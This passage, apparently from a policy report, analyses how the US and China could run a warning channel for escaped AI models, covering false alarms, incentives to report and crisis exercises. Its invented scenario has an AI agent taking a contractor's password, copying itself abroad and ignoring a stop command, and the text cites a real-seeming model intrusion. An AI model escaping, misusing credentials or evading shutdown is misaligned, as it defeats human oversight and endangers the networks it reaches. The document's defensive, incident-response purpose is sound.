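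An incident notification contains this kind of claim, since it names a server and a time and the receiver can look for the intrusion. Governments should keep these notifications separate from forecasts about extinction, because officials who reject the forecasts may still want the notifications. Trump's government proposed the incident channel to China six days after he called AI concerns a hoax, and both governments announced it within the same month.

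The dispute could still affect how officials in Beijing receive a warning. Zhou, writing for a newsletter on Chinese technology, sees the American argument as a struggle over who gets to define danger and set the rules. A Chinese official who agrees may assume that an American company is reporting an escaped model to advertise its power or hold back its competitors. Evidence that the official can check independently, such as addresses and accounts, would best counter that suspicion.

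### False alarms, near misses and dangers that people averted

How often warnings appear to be false depends on how people count them. Prepare Center's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, defines a false alarm as a warning followed by no event. Taken literally, this includes warnings that led people to prevent a disaster, a problem that also affects counts of false warnings about financial crises. The Weather Service's tornado figures also count a warning as false if a tornado struck just outside the area or time it covered.

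The millennium bug shows how hard it can be to tell whether people averted a danger. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting programs that stored years as two digits. Programmers found and repaired many real faults, but when few serious failures followed, many people decided that the danger had been a myth. Some countries that had spent little also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least part of the spending was unnecessary.

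AI incidents should often be easier to judge, because investigators can look for evidence of what the model had done before anyone stopped it. They could record each warning in one of these categories:

| Outcome | Example | Did the warning describe a real event? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A mislabelled test looked like an escape | No |
| Near miss | A model reached a hospital network but stopped without doing damage | Yes |
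| Danger averted | The receiver deleted a running copy before it could spread | Yes |
| Unresolved | The logs were missing | Unknown |

Suppose a channel carries 20 warnings, none of which leads to damage, and investigators find 12 false alarms, three near misses, two averted dangers and three unresolved cases. The false alarm ratio is 12 out of the 17 resolved cases, or 71%, whereas someone who counted only damage would call all 20 warnings false. Officials will be tempted to classify their mistakes as averted dangers, so they should use that category only when they can show that the event was real and that someone's action stopped it.

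### Which remedies work

Sending fewer warnings, the most obvious remedy, also means missing more real events. As the Weather Service tried harder to avoid false alarms in the 2010s, its false alarm ratio fell from 73% to 70%, while the share of tornadoes it warned about fell from 75% to 58%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. For every 100 tornadoes, this means about 68 fewer false alarms and 17 more misses. Misses hurt credibility too, since Ripberger and colleagues found that people trusted the Weather Service less if they thought it missed tornadoes.

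Stating the sender's confidence has the best experimental support, but it does not fully prevent the cry-wolf effect. In the *Weathering Climate Change* experiment, farmers received forecasts with probabilities but still lost confidence after false alarms. They also did worse in later rounds and would pay less for a real forecast service.

A stated probability gives officials a way to judge whether they are losing confidence too soon. If the sender gives each of 20 unrelated warnings a 5% chance of being real, there is a 36% chance that all 20 will be false. That chance drops below 5% only when there are at least 59 warnings. If the sender had given each warning a 50% chance, five false ones in a row would be enough to cast doubt on its estimates.

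Support for explaining errors comes more from professional advice than from experiments. The Prepare Center note says that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond just as much to the next warning, but that the same isn't true of repeated false alarms. A review of earlier work in *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* also recommends that governments explain false alarms because frequent ones damage their credibility. The explanation probably has to address the particular mistake. In another version of the road-salting game, explaining how the computer chose its advice did not raise students' trust or improve their decisions.

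After a false AI warning, the sender should say what caused it and what has changed. For example, the sender could write, "An authorised test was mislabelled in a log, and we have corrected the label," so that the receiver knows whether to expect the same mistake again. UC Irvine (2019) reported that many residents remained anxious for days after Hawaii's false missile alert, so a public explanation should also make clear that the danger is over.

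If some alerts went only to experts, the public would hear fewer warnings. Engineers and duty officers can use a watch with a 5% chance of being real, but most of the public can't act on it. In Carnation, Washington, repeated false alarms about a dam have led many residents to stop evacuating when the siren sounds, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The Ukrainian study offers some indirect support for reserving special messages for serious danger. People responded nearly twice as strongly to air alerts on days when the government also sent a special nationwide message, though those days may have seemed more dangerous anyway.

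Public attitudes to false alarms also vary. *Mobile Alert and Warning in the United States and Japan* reports that participants in a Japanese workshop thought officials should send an alert even if it turned out to be a "swing and miss". If a private warning leaks, the public may suspect a cover-up. Governments could limit this risk by keeping watches and most alerts confidential at first, telling the public at once if people need to act, and publishing a summary later.

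That summary could be part of a yearly record of all past warnings. The record would give the number of warnings at each confidence level and how each one ended, without naming the networks. No study has tested whether publishing such a record increases trust. It could reduce trust at first, because most people in the tornado survey thought false alarms were much rarer than they were. But others could use the figures to challenge an official who claims that "these warnings are always wrong", or a sender who habitually overstates its confidence.

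The two governments could also use the record to measure the cry-wolf effect on their own officials. They would compare how long the receiver took to acknowledge warnings, and how many of the promised searches it completed, before and after false alarms. If responses became slower or less thorough, the governments would have a reason to change the staffing or the threshold before a real escape.

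## Making it safe to report early and honestly

A warning channel contains only what people choose to report. The developer is usually the first to know that a model has escaped, but most of the harm from reporting it falls on the developer, while much of the benefit goes to strangers whose networks the model might reach. A developer that has already deleted the only copy it knows of may see no reason to tell anyone.

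### When reporting pays

Let C be the immediate cost of reporting and q the chance that somebody finds out anyway. Let P be the extra penalty for concealment, meaning everything the company would lose on being found out that it would keep if the secret held. A company that counts only money reports when:

q × P > C

Suppose a company finds that its model copied itself to a rented server abroad. Reporting this would cost the company $30 million in legal fees, lost customers and a delayed release. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the incident is discovered, which would cost it $100 million. The expected cost of silence is therefore $20 million, so the company doesn't report. The table shows how different policies change its decision.

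| Policy | q | P | C | q × P | Does it report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 20% | $100m | $30m | $20m | No |
| Outside monitoring and protection for whistleblowers | 40% | $100m | $30m | $40m | Yes |
| Higher penalty for concealment | 20% | $200m | $30m | $40m | Yes |
| Legal protection for prompt reports | 20% | $100m | $15m | $20m | Yes |
| $30m fine for the incident itself, reported or not | 20% | $130m | $60m | $26m | No |

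The fine in the last row may make companies more careful with their models, but it also makes them less willing to report, because a company that reports is certain to pay it, while one that stays silent pays only if somebody finds out.

Early reports are harder to obtain because the company doesn't yet know whether anything has happened. If the alarm is false, there is no incident for anyone to discover. With a 5% chance that the escape is real, the expected cost of silence falls from $20 million to $1 million, so the company will report only if reporting costs less than $1 million. A consultation message therefore has to be nearly free to send. Auditors could also look for alarms that a company logged but never reported, and penalise the company for staying silent even if the alarm proved false.

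### The disease model and false positives

Governments make a similar choice about outbreaks, except that a report can also bring help. Malani and Laxminarayan (2011), in *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, modelled a government with private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. An earlier draft, *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007), has these steps:

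1. The country decides how much to spend on looking for outbreaks.
2. If a test comes back positive, it decides whether to tell WHO.
3. If it reports, WHO sends medical help and trading partners restrict trade and travel.
4. The outbreak dies out or becomes an epidemic, which is less likely with help.

The country reports when:

v × (a − b) × L > S − R

Here v is the probability that a positive test is right, a is the chance of an epidemic without help, b is the chance with help, and L is the harm an epidemic would do to the country. S is the harm from the restrictions the country faces if it reports, and R is the harm from those it faces even if it doesn't.

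False positives discourage reporting because a country that reports one suffers restrictions and has no outbreak for WHO to help with. Suppose WHO's help would cut the chance of an epidemic from 50% to 20%, and an epidemic would cost the country $10 billion. If positive tests are always right, help is worth $3 billion, so the country would report even if restrictions cost it $2 billion. If only half of positive tests are right, help is worth $1.5 billion on average, and the country would not report.

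Restrictions based on suspicion, by contrast, encourage countries to report. If trading partners already impose restrictions that cost a country $1 billion because they fear a hidden outbreak, reporting adds only another $1 billion, so the country again chooses to report. Such restrictions are common. Poultry sales in Bulgaria fell by 60% in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu there.

A better test can reduce reporting, which is the model's least intuitive result. Trading partners who trust the test react more strongly to a report and worry less about silence, so S rises and R falls. Malani and Laxminarayan stress that this is not inevitable, since better tests also make help more valuable. They also found that a country that expects not to report has no reason to look for outbreaks. Similarly, a developer that expects reporting to do it serious harm could avoid reviews like the one that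 revealed the Medicare intrusion.

Outside audits might help. In the draft, the safest countries accept WHO audits to escape suspicion. The remaining countries then look riskier on average, which gives the next safest a reason to accept, and so on until only the riskiest hold out. The same could happen with AI developers if customers and governments trusted the auditor to notice poor monitoring.

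Some evidence suggests that real governments respond to these incentives. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) studied meningitis reports from 54 African countries. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Relative to the earlier trend, the share of countries reporting any cases then fell by about 5 percentage points a year. In 1996 an international group began supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show an epidemic, and the trend turned upwards by about 6 points a year.

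The fall was steepest in countries with little history of meningitis, which could most plausibly claim to have no cases. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no similar pattern. The evidence for the rise is firmer than the evidence for the fall, which looks weaker when measles is the comparison. WHO introduced a standard reporting method at about the same time as the vaccine scheme, so the scheme may not explain the whole rise.

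For an AI channel, help with the incident is the equivalent of the vaccine. A developer has more reason to report an escaped copy if the receiving government will find and delete the copy rather than only ask who was to blame.

### What happened to countries that reported

On 20 September 1994, a hospital in the Indian city of Surat admitted seven patients with symptoms like pneumonia, and two died within a day. Officials could declare plague at once or wait a week for laboratory confirmation, and they chose to declare it. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (Cash and Narasimhan, 2000), as many as 500,000 people fled the area, and within a week countries across Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean had stopped flights. Several Gulf states and Bangladesh stopped importing Indian food, and Italy embargoed all Indian goods, although WHO had asked for no restrictions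 on travel or trade.

India lost at least 2.2 million tourists, and most estimates put the total cost above $2 billion. A WHO team found evidence of a limited outbreak in Surat but no evidence of person-to-person spread in the major cities. A later Indian report found that no case met WHO's laboratory standard for plague. Some countries were still enforcing restrictions when the Los Angeles Times reported the WHO team's findings that October.

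Part of the damage came from how India counted cases. Doctors used a very broad definition, which produced 876 cases based on clinical signs alone, and foreign governments reacted to that number. Reporting suspected and confirmed cases separately might have calmed some of them. But Peru had laboratory evidence when it reported cholera in 1991, and it still lost more than $770 million in trade that year.

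South Africa had a similar experience in 2021, despite its excellent science. It reported the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus to WHO on 24 November, and Britain suspended flights the next day. Schermerhorn, Case and colleagues (2022), in *Fifteen Days in December*, counted 221 national travel policies in the first three weeks. Almost all the countries that banned entry or flights targeted the same seven southern African states. By 13 December, 90 countries had travel bans on South Africa, according to IATA's *Swift air travel recovery in South Africa as restrictions ease*.

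Fortune (2021) reported that guests cancelled some 56,000 hotel bookings in Cape Town, and Skift (2021) put the value of cancelled bookings across the country at one billion rand, or about $62 million. South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) said in *South Africa’s response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries* (2021) that the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". The flight suspensions also delayed laboratory supplies that researchers needed to study the variant.

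Some caution was reasonable, since nobody yet knew how dangerous Omicron was. The Center for Global Development's *The Updated International Health Regulations Need Better Rules for Travel Restrictions* points out that some of the countries that fought Covid-19 most successfully used heavy restrictions as part of their strategy. Keeping the bans after scientists had found the variant in at least 24 countries is harder to defend. Only four governments lifted their entry bans entirely within the three weeks, and only 15% of the restrictions had a stated end date.

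### A weak rule against overreaction

Under the International Health Regulations, countries agree to report early, and in return others agree to limit their restrictions. Article 43 of the Regulations, as amended in 2024, lets a country go further than WHO recommends, but its measures must be based on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. If the country refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. It must also review its measures within three months.

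WHO can ask a country to reconsider but cannot order it to. The affected country can request talks, but it can force arbitration only if both countries have agreed to accept it. The 2024 amendments created a committee to improve compliance, but its mandate is "non-punitive".

Many governments ignore the rule. During the West African Ebola epidemic, 23% of the countries with available information banned foreigners arriving from the worst-affected states (*Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*). When WHO asked some governments to justify their Ebola measures, they replied that the measures were not "health-related" (Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020, *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks*). By the time WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency, 60% of its members had already adopted some travel measure (*The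 adoption of international travel measures during the first year*).

The wording is also open to interpretation. *Travel restrictions and variants of concern* (Meier, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2022) criticises the Omicron bans but accepts that travel restrictions can be lawful when evidence supports them and no milder measure is feasible. In the first days of an outbreak, a government can nearly always claim that the evidence is uncertain.

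The United States and China could make a firmer promise. Any restriction that a government imposed because of a warning would name the systems it covered, come with a written reason within 48 hours and expire after seven days unless renewed. A government could easily meet these terms when blocking one compromised server, but not when blocking every American cloud provider. No court would enforce the promise, but each government would have a reason to keep it because it might be the next to report, a concern Italy did not have when it embargoed goods from India.

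### When a secret gets out

Governments can also try to protect the sender by keeping the warning secret, but the warning may leak. In August 2007 the markets that funded Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, stopped lending. The Bank of England agreed to give it emergency support. On the evening of 13 September, before any official announcement, the BBC reported that the bank had asked for help. Customers queued outside branches the next morning and withdrew about £1 billion that day.

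Officials said the bank was solvent, but customers had good reason to withdraw their money because deposit insurance fully covered only the first £2,000. The run subsided after the government promised on 17 September to guarantee deposits. If an AI warning leaks, governments should likewise tell the public what to do and what is protecting them, since reassurance alone may sound like an attempt to hide something. Both governments should prepare that statement before they send a confidential warning.

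Authorities can sometimes keep an emergency secret. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England lent RBS and HBOS up to £61.6 billion. The public learned of the loans only a year later, and there was no run. But Lloyds shareholders voted that November to take over HBOS without knowing about its emergency loan. Keeping an AI incident secret could similarly leave a hospital using software that both governments knew to be unsafe.

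The European Union set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for dangers to the whole financial system. The ESRB decides case by case whether to keep a warning confidential or publish it, and publication requires two thirds of the votes cast. It can also issue recommendations, which, unlike warnings, require recipients to act or explain why they have not.

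The ESRB's public warnings about housing markets had limited results on their own. It warned eight countries in November 2016, and by September 2019 it judged that six had not done enough and sent them recommendations. Recommendations may work better. Austria received one, published in February 2022, and made limits on mortgage lending binding that August. Austrian officials had their own reasons to worry about mortgages, though, so the recommendation may not be the only reason they acted. The ESRB also issues confidential warnings, which outsiders cannot judge.

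A channel for AI warnings could keep a notification confidential at first and require the receiver to reply within a week, saying what it did or why it did nothing. The sender would then know whether its report had been useful, which would give it a reason to send the next one.

### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

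The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn. The system has received more than two million reports.

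The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for a pilot who reports within ten days, as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has not committed another in the previous five years. It can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The scheme cuts C in the reporting rule nearly to zero for near misses, and pilots have a reason to use it even when discovery is unlikely. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot show how common a problem is. No one can separate the scheme's effect on crashes from the effects of better aircraft and training.

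An AI version of aviation's confidential reporting would need a body that collects reports but does not punish, with enough engineers to understand what it receives. A government safety institute could do this if it had no enforcement role. Removing names would protect reporters less than it does in aviation, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a technical description might identify the developer. The scheme would best suit near misses, because a report of a suspected escape must go to the contact point and name the company.

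### What would make AI developers report

Lawsuits are one of the larger costs a developer faces after reporting an escape. A victim's lawyers could use the report as evidence, so the company's lawyers will want to delay it and remove anything definite. A 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks, known as CIRCIA, keeps the required reports out of court but leaves the company's other records open to victims. An AI law could give the same protection to any report sent within 24 hours.

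A developer may also fear that rivals will use the news to win its customers, or that a regulator will hold back its next model while competitors release theirs. Keeping reports confidential reduces this risk, and California's SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests. A shared deadline also helps, because a company loses less by admitting a problem when its competitors must admit theirs.

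Penalties for concealment are small. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size takes in more than $1 million a day, so even if discovery were certain, the fine alone would not justify a report that delayed a release by a day. Lost trust is a bigger threat, as OpenAI found after the Medicare incident. Other companies can't easily tell whether OpenAI suffered for the intrusion or for the delay in reporting it, so governments should state how much more lightly they will treat a prompt report.

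A penalty for late reporting can discourage companies that have already missed the deadline from reporting at all. In the example with legal protection, reporting costs $15 million and silence has an expected cost of $20 million. A $10 million late fine would raise the cost of reporting to $25 million, making silence cheaper again. The fine for a late but voluntary report would have to stay below $5 million in this case. It could start low and rise each day, with a much larger penalty for companies that never report. Resources for the Future's *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks* (2009) suggests a similar approach for disease, with sanctions in proportion to the size of the outbreak when the country reports it.

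Whistleblowers make it more likely that an incident will be discovered. If 50 employees know about one and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the authorities, there is a 39% chance that at least one will, rising to 64% if each has a 2% chance. Employees influence one another, so the true numbers could be lower, but even modest protection might affect whether a company decides to report an incident or hide it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who are responsible for managing critical safety risks and report serious dangers. A contractor who saw the same evidence might not have that protection. WHO's use of unofficial sources has a similar effect on governments by making outbreaks harder to hide, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*.

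### What would make governments report

A government that passes a developer's report to a rival admits that one of its leading companies lost control of a model. The rival may use the admission to bar that country's AI products or persuade other countries to do so. Beijing might also fear that Washington would use the escape of a Chinese model to justify tighter chip export controls, or use details of the model to work out which chips had trained it.

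The two governments could promise not to use warnings to justify trade measures, but this would be hard to check because officials can nearly always find another reason for an export control they already want. A sender should therefore assume that intelligence and trade officials will read every message, and include only what the receiver needs to find and stop the model.

Existing restrictions reduce this problem. In Malani and Laxminarayan's model, only the restrictions that a report would add discourage reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so they would lose no customers there over a warning to Beijing. They have more to lose in Europe or India if the warning leaks. Chinese developers that give their models away have users in many countries and may have more to fear from a warning that becomes public.

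### Whether protection weakens accountability

People harmed by an escaped model may reasonably object that a company should not avoid blame by confessing quickly. Protecting developers who report early could also make them careless. Resources for the Future raises this danger for disease outbreaks, comparing countries that can count on help to banks that expect a bailout.

The size of the concession matters. In the earlier example, the unprotected company stays silent. Victims who never hear about an intrusion cannot sue over it, so the company pays $100 million in only one case out of five, an expected loss of $20 million. With legal protection, it pays $15 million every time. Its expected loss falls by a quarter, and the authorities learn of every incident instead of one in five.

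That reply fails if the protection covers the reported conduct as well as the report. Victims should keep their right to compensation, and regulators should still be able to punish recklessness they can prove from other records. A company that repeatedly reports the same fault without repairing it should lose its protection, much as a pilot does after a second violation within five years.

Aviation is also an imperfect precedent for protecting companies. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake may die from it, and so has a strong reason to be careful whatever the regulator does. Executives who decide to release a model early rarely face that risk. It therefore makes sense to give an engineer who reports an error nearly complete protection from punishment, and the company much less.

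## Rehearsing the rules on one invented incident

Rules that each look sensible can still fail together, and real escapes are too rare to show where they fail. Nuclear and health agencies have the same problem, so they rehearse with invented emergencies. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers rehearse their escalation procedures in the same way.

### Nuclear and disease exercises

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs exercises called ConvEx at three levels. The simplest check whether each country's contact point answers and how quickly. Others practise one procedure, such as asking for help. The largest, held every three to five years, simulate a whole emergency. One of these, in June 2025, simulated an accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear plant, and the IAEA (2025) announced the participation of more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations.

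The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014) gives timings for an earlier exercise, in which terrorists set off radioactive bombs at a Moroccan port and in Marrakech. Morocco's first notice described the situation as of 07:20. It reached the IAEA at 08:20, and other countries could read it at 08:46. After the Marrakech explosion that evening, the same steps took 33 minutes instead of 86.

Morocco sent four notices on the standard form, and the IAEA published each within 39 minutes. Of the 13 emailed documents it published, seven took more than two hours, including a warning that the terrorists had threatened further attacks. An AI channel should therefore use its form for updates as well as first warnings.

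Most countries that answered a follow-up questionnaire said they would wait no more than six hours for official information before acting on whatever they had. Only one had contacted its neighbours about protective measures, and the IAEA saw little or no improvement in this since the 2005 and 2008 exercises. A government that sends one AI warning and then nothing more for a day should expect the receiver to act on rumours.

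Health officials in 31 countries and areas also practised their communication duties under the International Health Regulations in December 2025, according to WHO's *Getting ready for the next pandemic* (2025). WHO's *Practicing today for tomorrow's emergencies* (2026) describes a two-day exercise the following April in which 26 countries and territories responded to a fictional bacterium. The exercise tested how information moved between countries and how they deployed emergency staff.

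### Rehearsals of an AI crisis

AI rehearsals have mostly been tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario in assigned roles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions that RAND ran from spring 2025. Fifty players in all took the roles of senior US officials after a fictional cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players who suspected China wanted to deter it around Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI agent wanted China's help in locking down networks. The US could not easily do both.

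The players then learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. In all four sessions, they said it would help to have a back channel to China already in place. They also looked for steps worth taking no matter who was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres. That is a good reason for the early alert levels to require the same precautions regardless of the cause.

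Agreed thresholds would have saved time in three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior officials debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. The scenario involved criminals misusing a model, so it did not test an escape. An April 2025 simulation in Washington came closer to testing one, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. One participant said "no plan, no manual" existed for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

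In an unofficial US-China role-play that an official described to DefenseScoop (2024), an algorithm's mistake led one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot. Participants quickly agreed that neither government would believe it was an accident. A future exercise could test whether such a claim is more convincing when it comes with a list of addresses that the receiver can check. Unofficial meetings of American and Chinese experts already cover loss of control, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, so these experts could try the exercise before their governments are ready to.

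### What rehearsals leave untested

An exercise usually gives its players the evidence. RAND's players started with an obvious attack and later learned its cause, so the game could not show whether anyone would have noticed a quiet escape. Morocco's script allowed an hour for the first notice, and staff had held a drill the month before, so its timings are a poor guide to a real emergency on an ordinary night. Turkey made its own test harder by not telling its foreign ministry or its embassy in Morocco beforehand.

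Governments and organisations also graded themselves in the 2013 exercise. Only 17 of the 26 evaluations included a grade for how well the participant had met its objectives, and most of those grades were "satisfactory" or "excellent". No exercise can show how often real alarms will be false, or whether a minister would admit a failure that could cost a national company billions.

A fault found in an exercise may still go unrepaired. *Crisis Exercises*, a paper on exercise design, cites a 2020 review in which problems with communication and situational awareness recurred for more than 13 years. Each fault needs a named person to fix it and a date for testing the repair.

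### An invented escape

The following incident is invented, and so are its probabilities and costs. It applies the rules suggested earlier, which no government has adopted.

An American developer is testing an agent that runs on an AI model small enough to fit on one powerful server, so a copy could run without the developer's computers. The test is supposed to use only machines in the United States. At hour 0, a monitor reports that the agent has been exchanging data for five hours with one server in Singapore and another in Shanghai. An engineer orders the agent to stop. The American machines confirm that they have stopped, but the two foreign servers do not respond.

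Control is lost if a copy is running that the developer cannot stop. The table follows the incident to two different endings.

| Time and ending | Probability that control is lost | Threshold that applies | Who is told | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, both | 12% | 2%, for a first call | The US contact point at once; Beijing and Singapore at hour 1 | Watch from hour 1 |
| Hour 6, both | 46% | 50%, for an alert | The same offices, plus senior officials on call | Watch |
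| Hour 24, misconfigured test | Under 1% | 2%, below which the watch ends | Everyone who received the watch | None |
| Hour 24, still running | Over 99% | 80%, for disconnecting machines | The same people, plus technical teams and officials who can order a shutdown | Emergency |
| Hour 72, misconfigured test | About 0.1% | None | Everyone who received the watch | None |
| Hour 72, still running | 26% that a copy survives | 2%, for an all-clear | Everyone involved at hour 24 | Emergency |

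### The first six hours

In the earlier example, a single flag from the monitor had a 4.5% chance of being real. The engineers think silence after a stop command is only three times as likely if control has been lost, because firewalls sometimes block replies in harmless cases. The silence therefore raises the probability to 12%.

The developer and the US contact point have an hour for quick checks. The test register lists this test but no foreign machines. The cloud provider in Singapore says that the server is busy and that a contractor rents it. The provider will not look inside without permission from the contractor, whose office is closed.

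At hour 1 the American duty officer sends Beijing a consultation message at watch level. Singapore is not part of the US-China channel, so the officer telephones Singapore's cybersecurity agency and sends it the same text: "During a test, an AI agent contacted the address below in your country. We ordered it to stop and cannot confirm that it has. Is the machine still active? Please keep its logs." On the form, the officer rates confidence as low and lists the developer's records as the only evidence.

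A Chinese officer acknowledges the message after 40 minutes. By hour 6, the Shanghai data centre has found matching traffic and reports that the server has also connected to four neighbouring machines. These records come from a separate source but cannot show whether somebody allowed the connections. The American team judges the records six times as likely if control has been lost as if it has not, which raises the probability of lost control to 46%.

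The incident narrowly stays at watch level. If the team had judged the records eight times as likely, the figure would have been 53%, enough to raise the level to an alert. Senior officials should know how much the level depends on that guess. The update to both countries reads: "Your records match ours. We have found nobody who authorised these connections, and we still cannot confirm that the agent has stopped. We are trying to reach the contractor."

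### If the test was misconfigured

At hour 9 the contractor opens its office and explains that it rents out all these machines as a practice network for security tests, and that the developer had permission to use them. An engineer had pasted the list of addresses into the settings for the wrong test. The contractor's firewall had blocked the replies to the stop command.

By hour 24 the contractor has switched off the machines, and staff in Shanghai and Singapore have found no copy of the model on them. The team judges these findings 100 times as likely if the incident is harmless as if it is a real runaway, so the probability of a runaway falls below 1%. The contact point writes: "We withdraw our watch. The agent was using practice machines that it had permission to use, because an engineer gave it the wrong list. We have found no copy of the model on them." The receivers call the American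 contact point on the number they have on file before they stand down.

At hour 72 a final message reads, "The developer now checks every address against its test register before a test starts." Both governments record the incident as a false alarm.

### If the system was still running

In the other ending, the contractor says at hour 9 that it gave no permission. Its password was in a file that the agent could read. The American team judges this answer ten times as likely if control has been lost as if it has not, which raises the probability of lost control to 90%. The head of the contact point issues an alert, and operators in both countries start to isolate the affected machines.

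At hour 20, Chinese engineers find that files on the neighbouring machines match the model's fingerprint. Copies are now known to be running outside the developer's control, so a senior American official raises the level to emergency. The message reads: "Copies of the agent are running on several machines in your country. Nobody ordered this. Please isolate the machines listed below and search for the attached fingerprint. Our engineers are on the line now."

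The number of machines running the agent doubles every 12 hours, from two at hour 0 to eight at hour 24, when the operators stop the spread. They erase all eight copies by hour 48. As in the earlier all-clear example, assume a 30% chance that another copy survived and a 20% chance of finding it each day. If a day of searching finds nothing, the probability that a copy survived is still 26% at hour 72.

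The update at hour 72 therefore says: "We have removed eight copies and know of no others. The attached list shows the networks nobody has searched. The emergency level remains in force." Gruetzemacher (2026) warns in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that lifting containment before eliminating the threat puts everyone back where they started, because a contained system may have left dormant copies elsewhere.

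The rehearsal exposes a gap in the rules. The confidence score at first measured the chance that the agent had escaped, which is now almost certain. The 26% is the chance that a copy survives. An officer who entered 26% on the form would get an alert, while one who entered 99% for the escape would get an emergency. The form should ask for both numbers.

A narrow definition could also have prevented the first call. Gruetzemacher counts an incident as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Erasing eight copies might not count as extremely costly, and nobody could have known the cost at hour 1.

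### What each rule cost and gained

The next table compares the rules used with stricter and looser ones. It assumes that each hour's delay in calling or protecting systems lets the agent spread for another hour.

| Rule | If the test was misconfigured | If the system was still running |
|---|---|---|
| First call at 2%, alert at 50% (the rules used) | One false alarm and about 100 hours of staff time | Call at hour 1; 8 machines affected |
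| First call at 50% | No call | Call at hour 9; 13 machines |
| First call only after an injury | No call | No call by hour 72; 128 machines |
| First call without the one-hour check | The same false alarm, an hour earlier | Call at hour 0; still about 8 machines |
| Alert at 40% | Shanghai isolates harmless machines for about three hours | Alert at hour 6; 7 machines |
| Alert at 95% | No change | Protection starts at hour 20; 15 machines |

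A 50% threshold for the first call would have blocked evidence that helped raise the probability. The Shanghai records arrived only because Washington had asked for them. Without them, the probability would have stayed at 12% until the contractor answered, then risen to 59%.

In this incident, it would have made no difference whether negotiators set the threshold at 2% or 5%, because any threshold up to 12% would have produced the same call at hour 1. Any threshold between 12% and 59% would have delayed the call to hour 9 in one ending and prevented it in the other.

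On these numbers, it is unclear whether the early call was worth making. At a probability of 12%, it was worth making only if the five extra machines would do at least seven times as much harm as the false alarm. Five hospital servers would do that much harm, though five idle practice machines might not. If the agent had doubled every four hours, the same delay would have meant 512 machines instead of 128. The best argument for calling early is that officials did not know the doubling time at hour 1.

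A phone number that someone at the contractor answered at night would have helped more than any change of threshold in the table. If the register had listed one, the developer could have found the explanation within the first hour and not sent the false alarm. In the other ending, the contractor's denial would have raised the probability to 59% by hour 1, so an alert could have gone out eight hours sooner and stopped the spread at five machines.

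### A scorecard

A warning system needs several performance measures, because officials can improve any one of them by making another worse. The limits in the last column are judgements.

| Measure | How to count it | What should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to notice | From the model's first unauthorised act to the first message abroad, with detection and sending timed separately | Sending takes more than an hour after detection when a model has reached a foreign network |
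| Share of messages acknowledged on time | Real messages and surprise tests that a person acknowledges within an hour | More than two late replies in 52 weekly tests |
| False alarm ratio by level | False alarms divided by resolved warnings at each level | More than half of emergencies are false, or fewer than half of low-confidence watches are |
| Misses found afterwards | Real events without a timely warning, found through audits, victims or the press | A company had logged the event and told nobody |
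| Agreement between assessors | Officers from both countries score the same 20 invented cases twice a year | They disagree on whether to call or whether to declare an emergency |

In the ending where the system was still running, the notice came six hours after the event, and no one detected the event for the first five. OpenAI took 83 days to notify Services Australia of the Medicare intrusion.

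A low-confidence watch means a probability between 2% and 50%, so most such watches should turn out to be false. If most prove real, officers are probably waiting too long to send them. An emergency requires at least 50% confidence, so over the long run no more than about half of emergencies should be false.

Misses are the hardest to count, but comparing two separate lists of events can give a rough estimate of how many nobody found. Suppose the channel carried warnings of 12 real events in a year, and outside investigators who had not seen its records found ten, six of which were also on the channel's list. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. The two lists contain 16 different events, which leaves about four that nobody found. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous events tend to appear on both lists.

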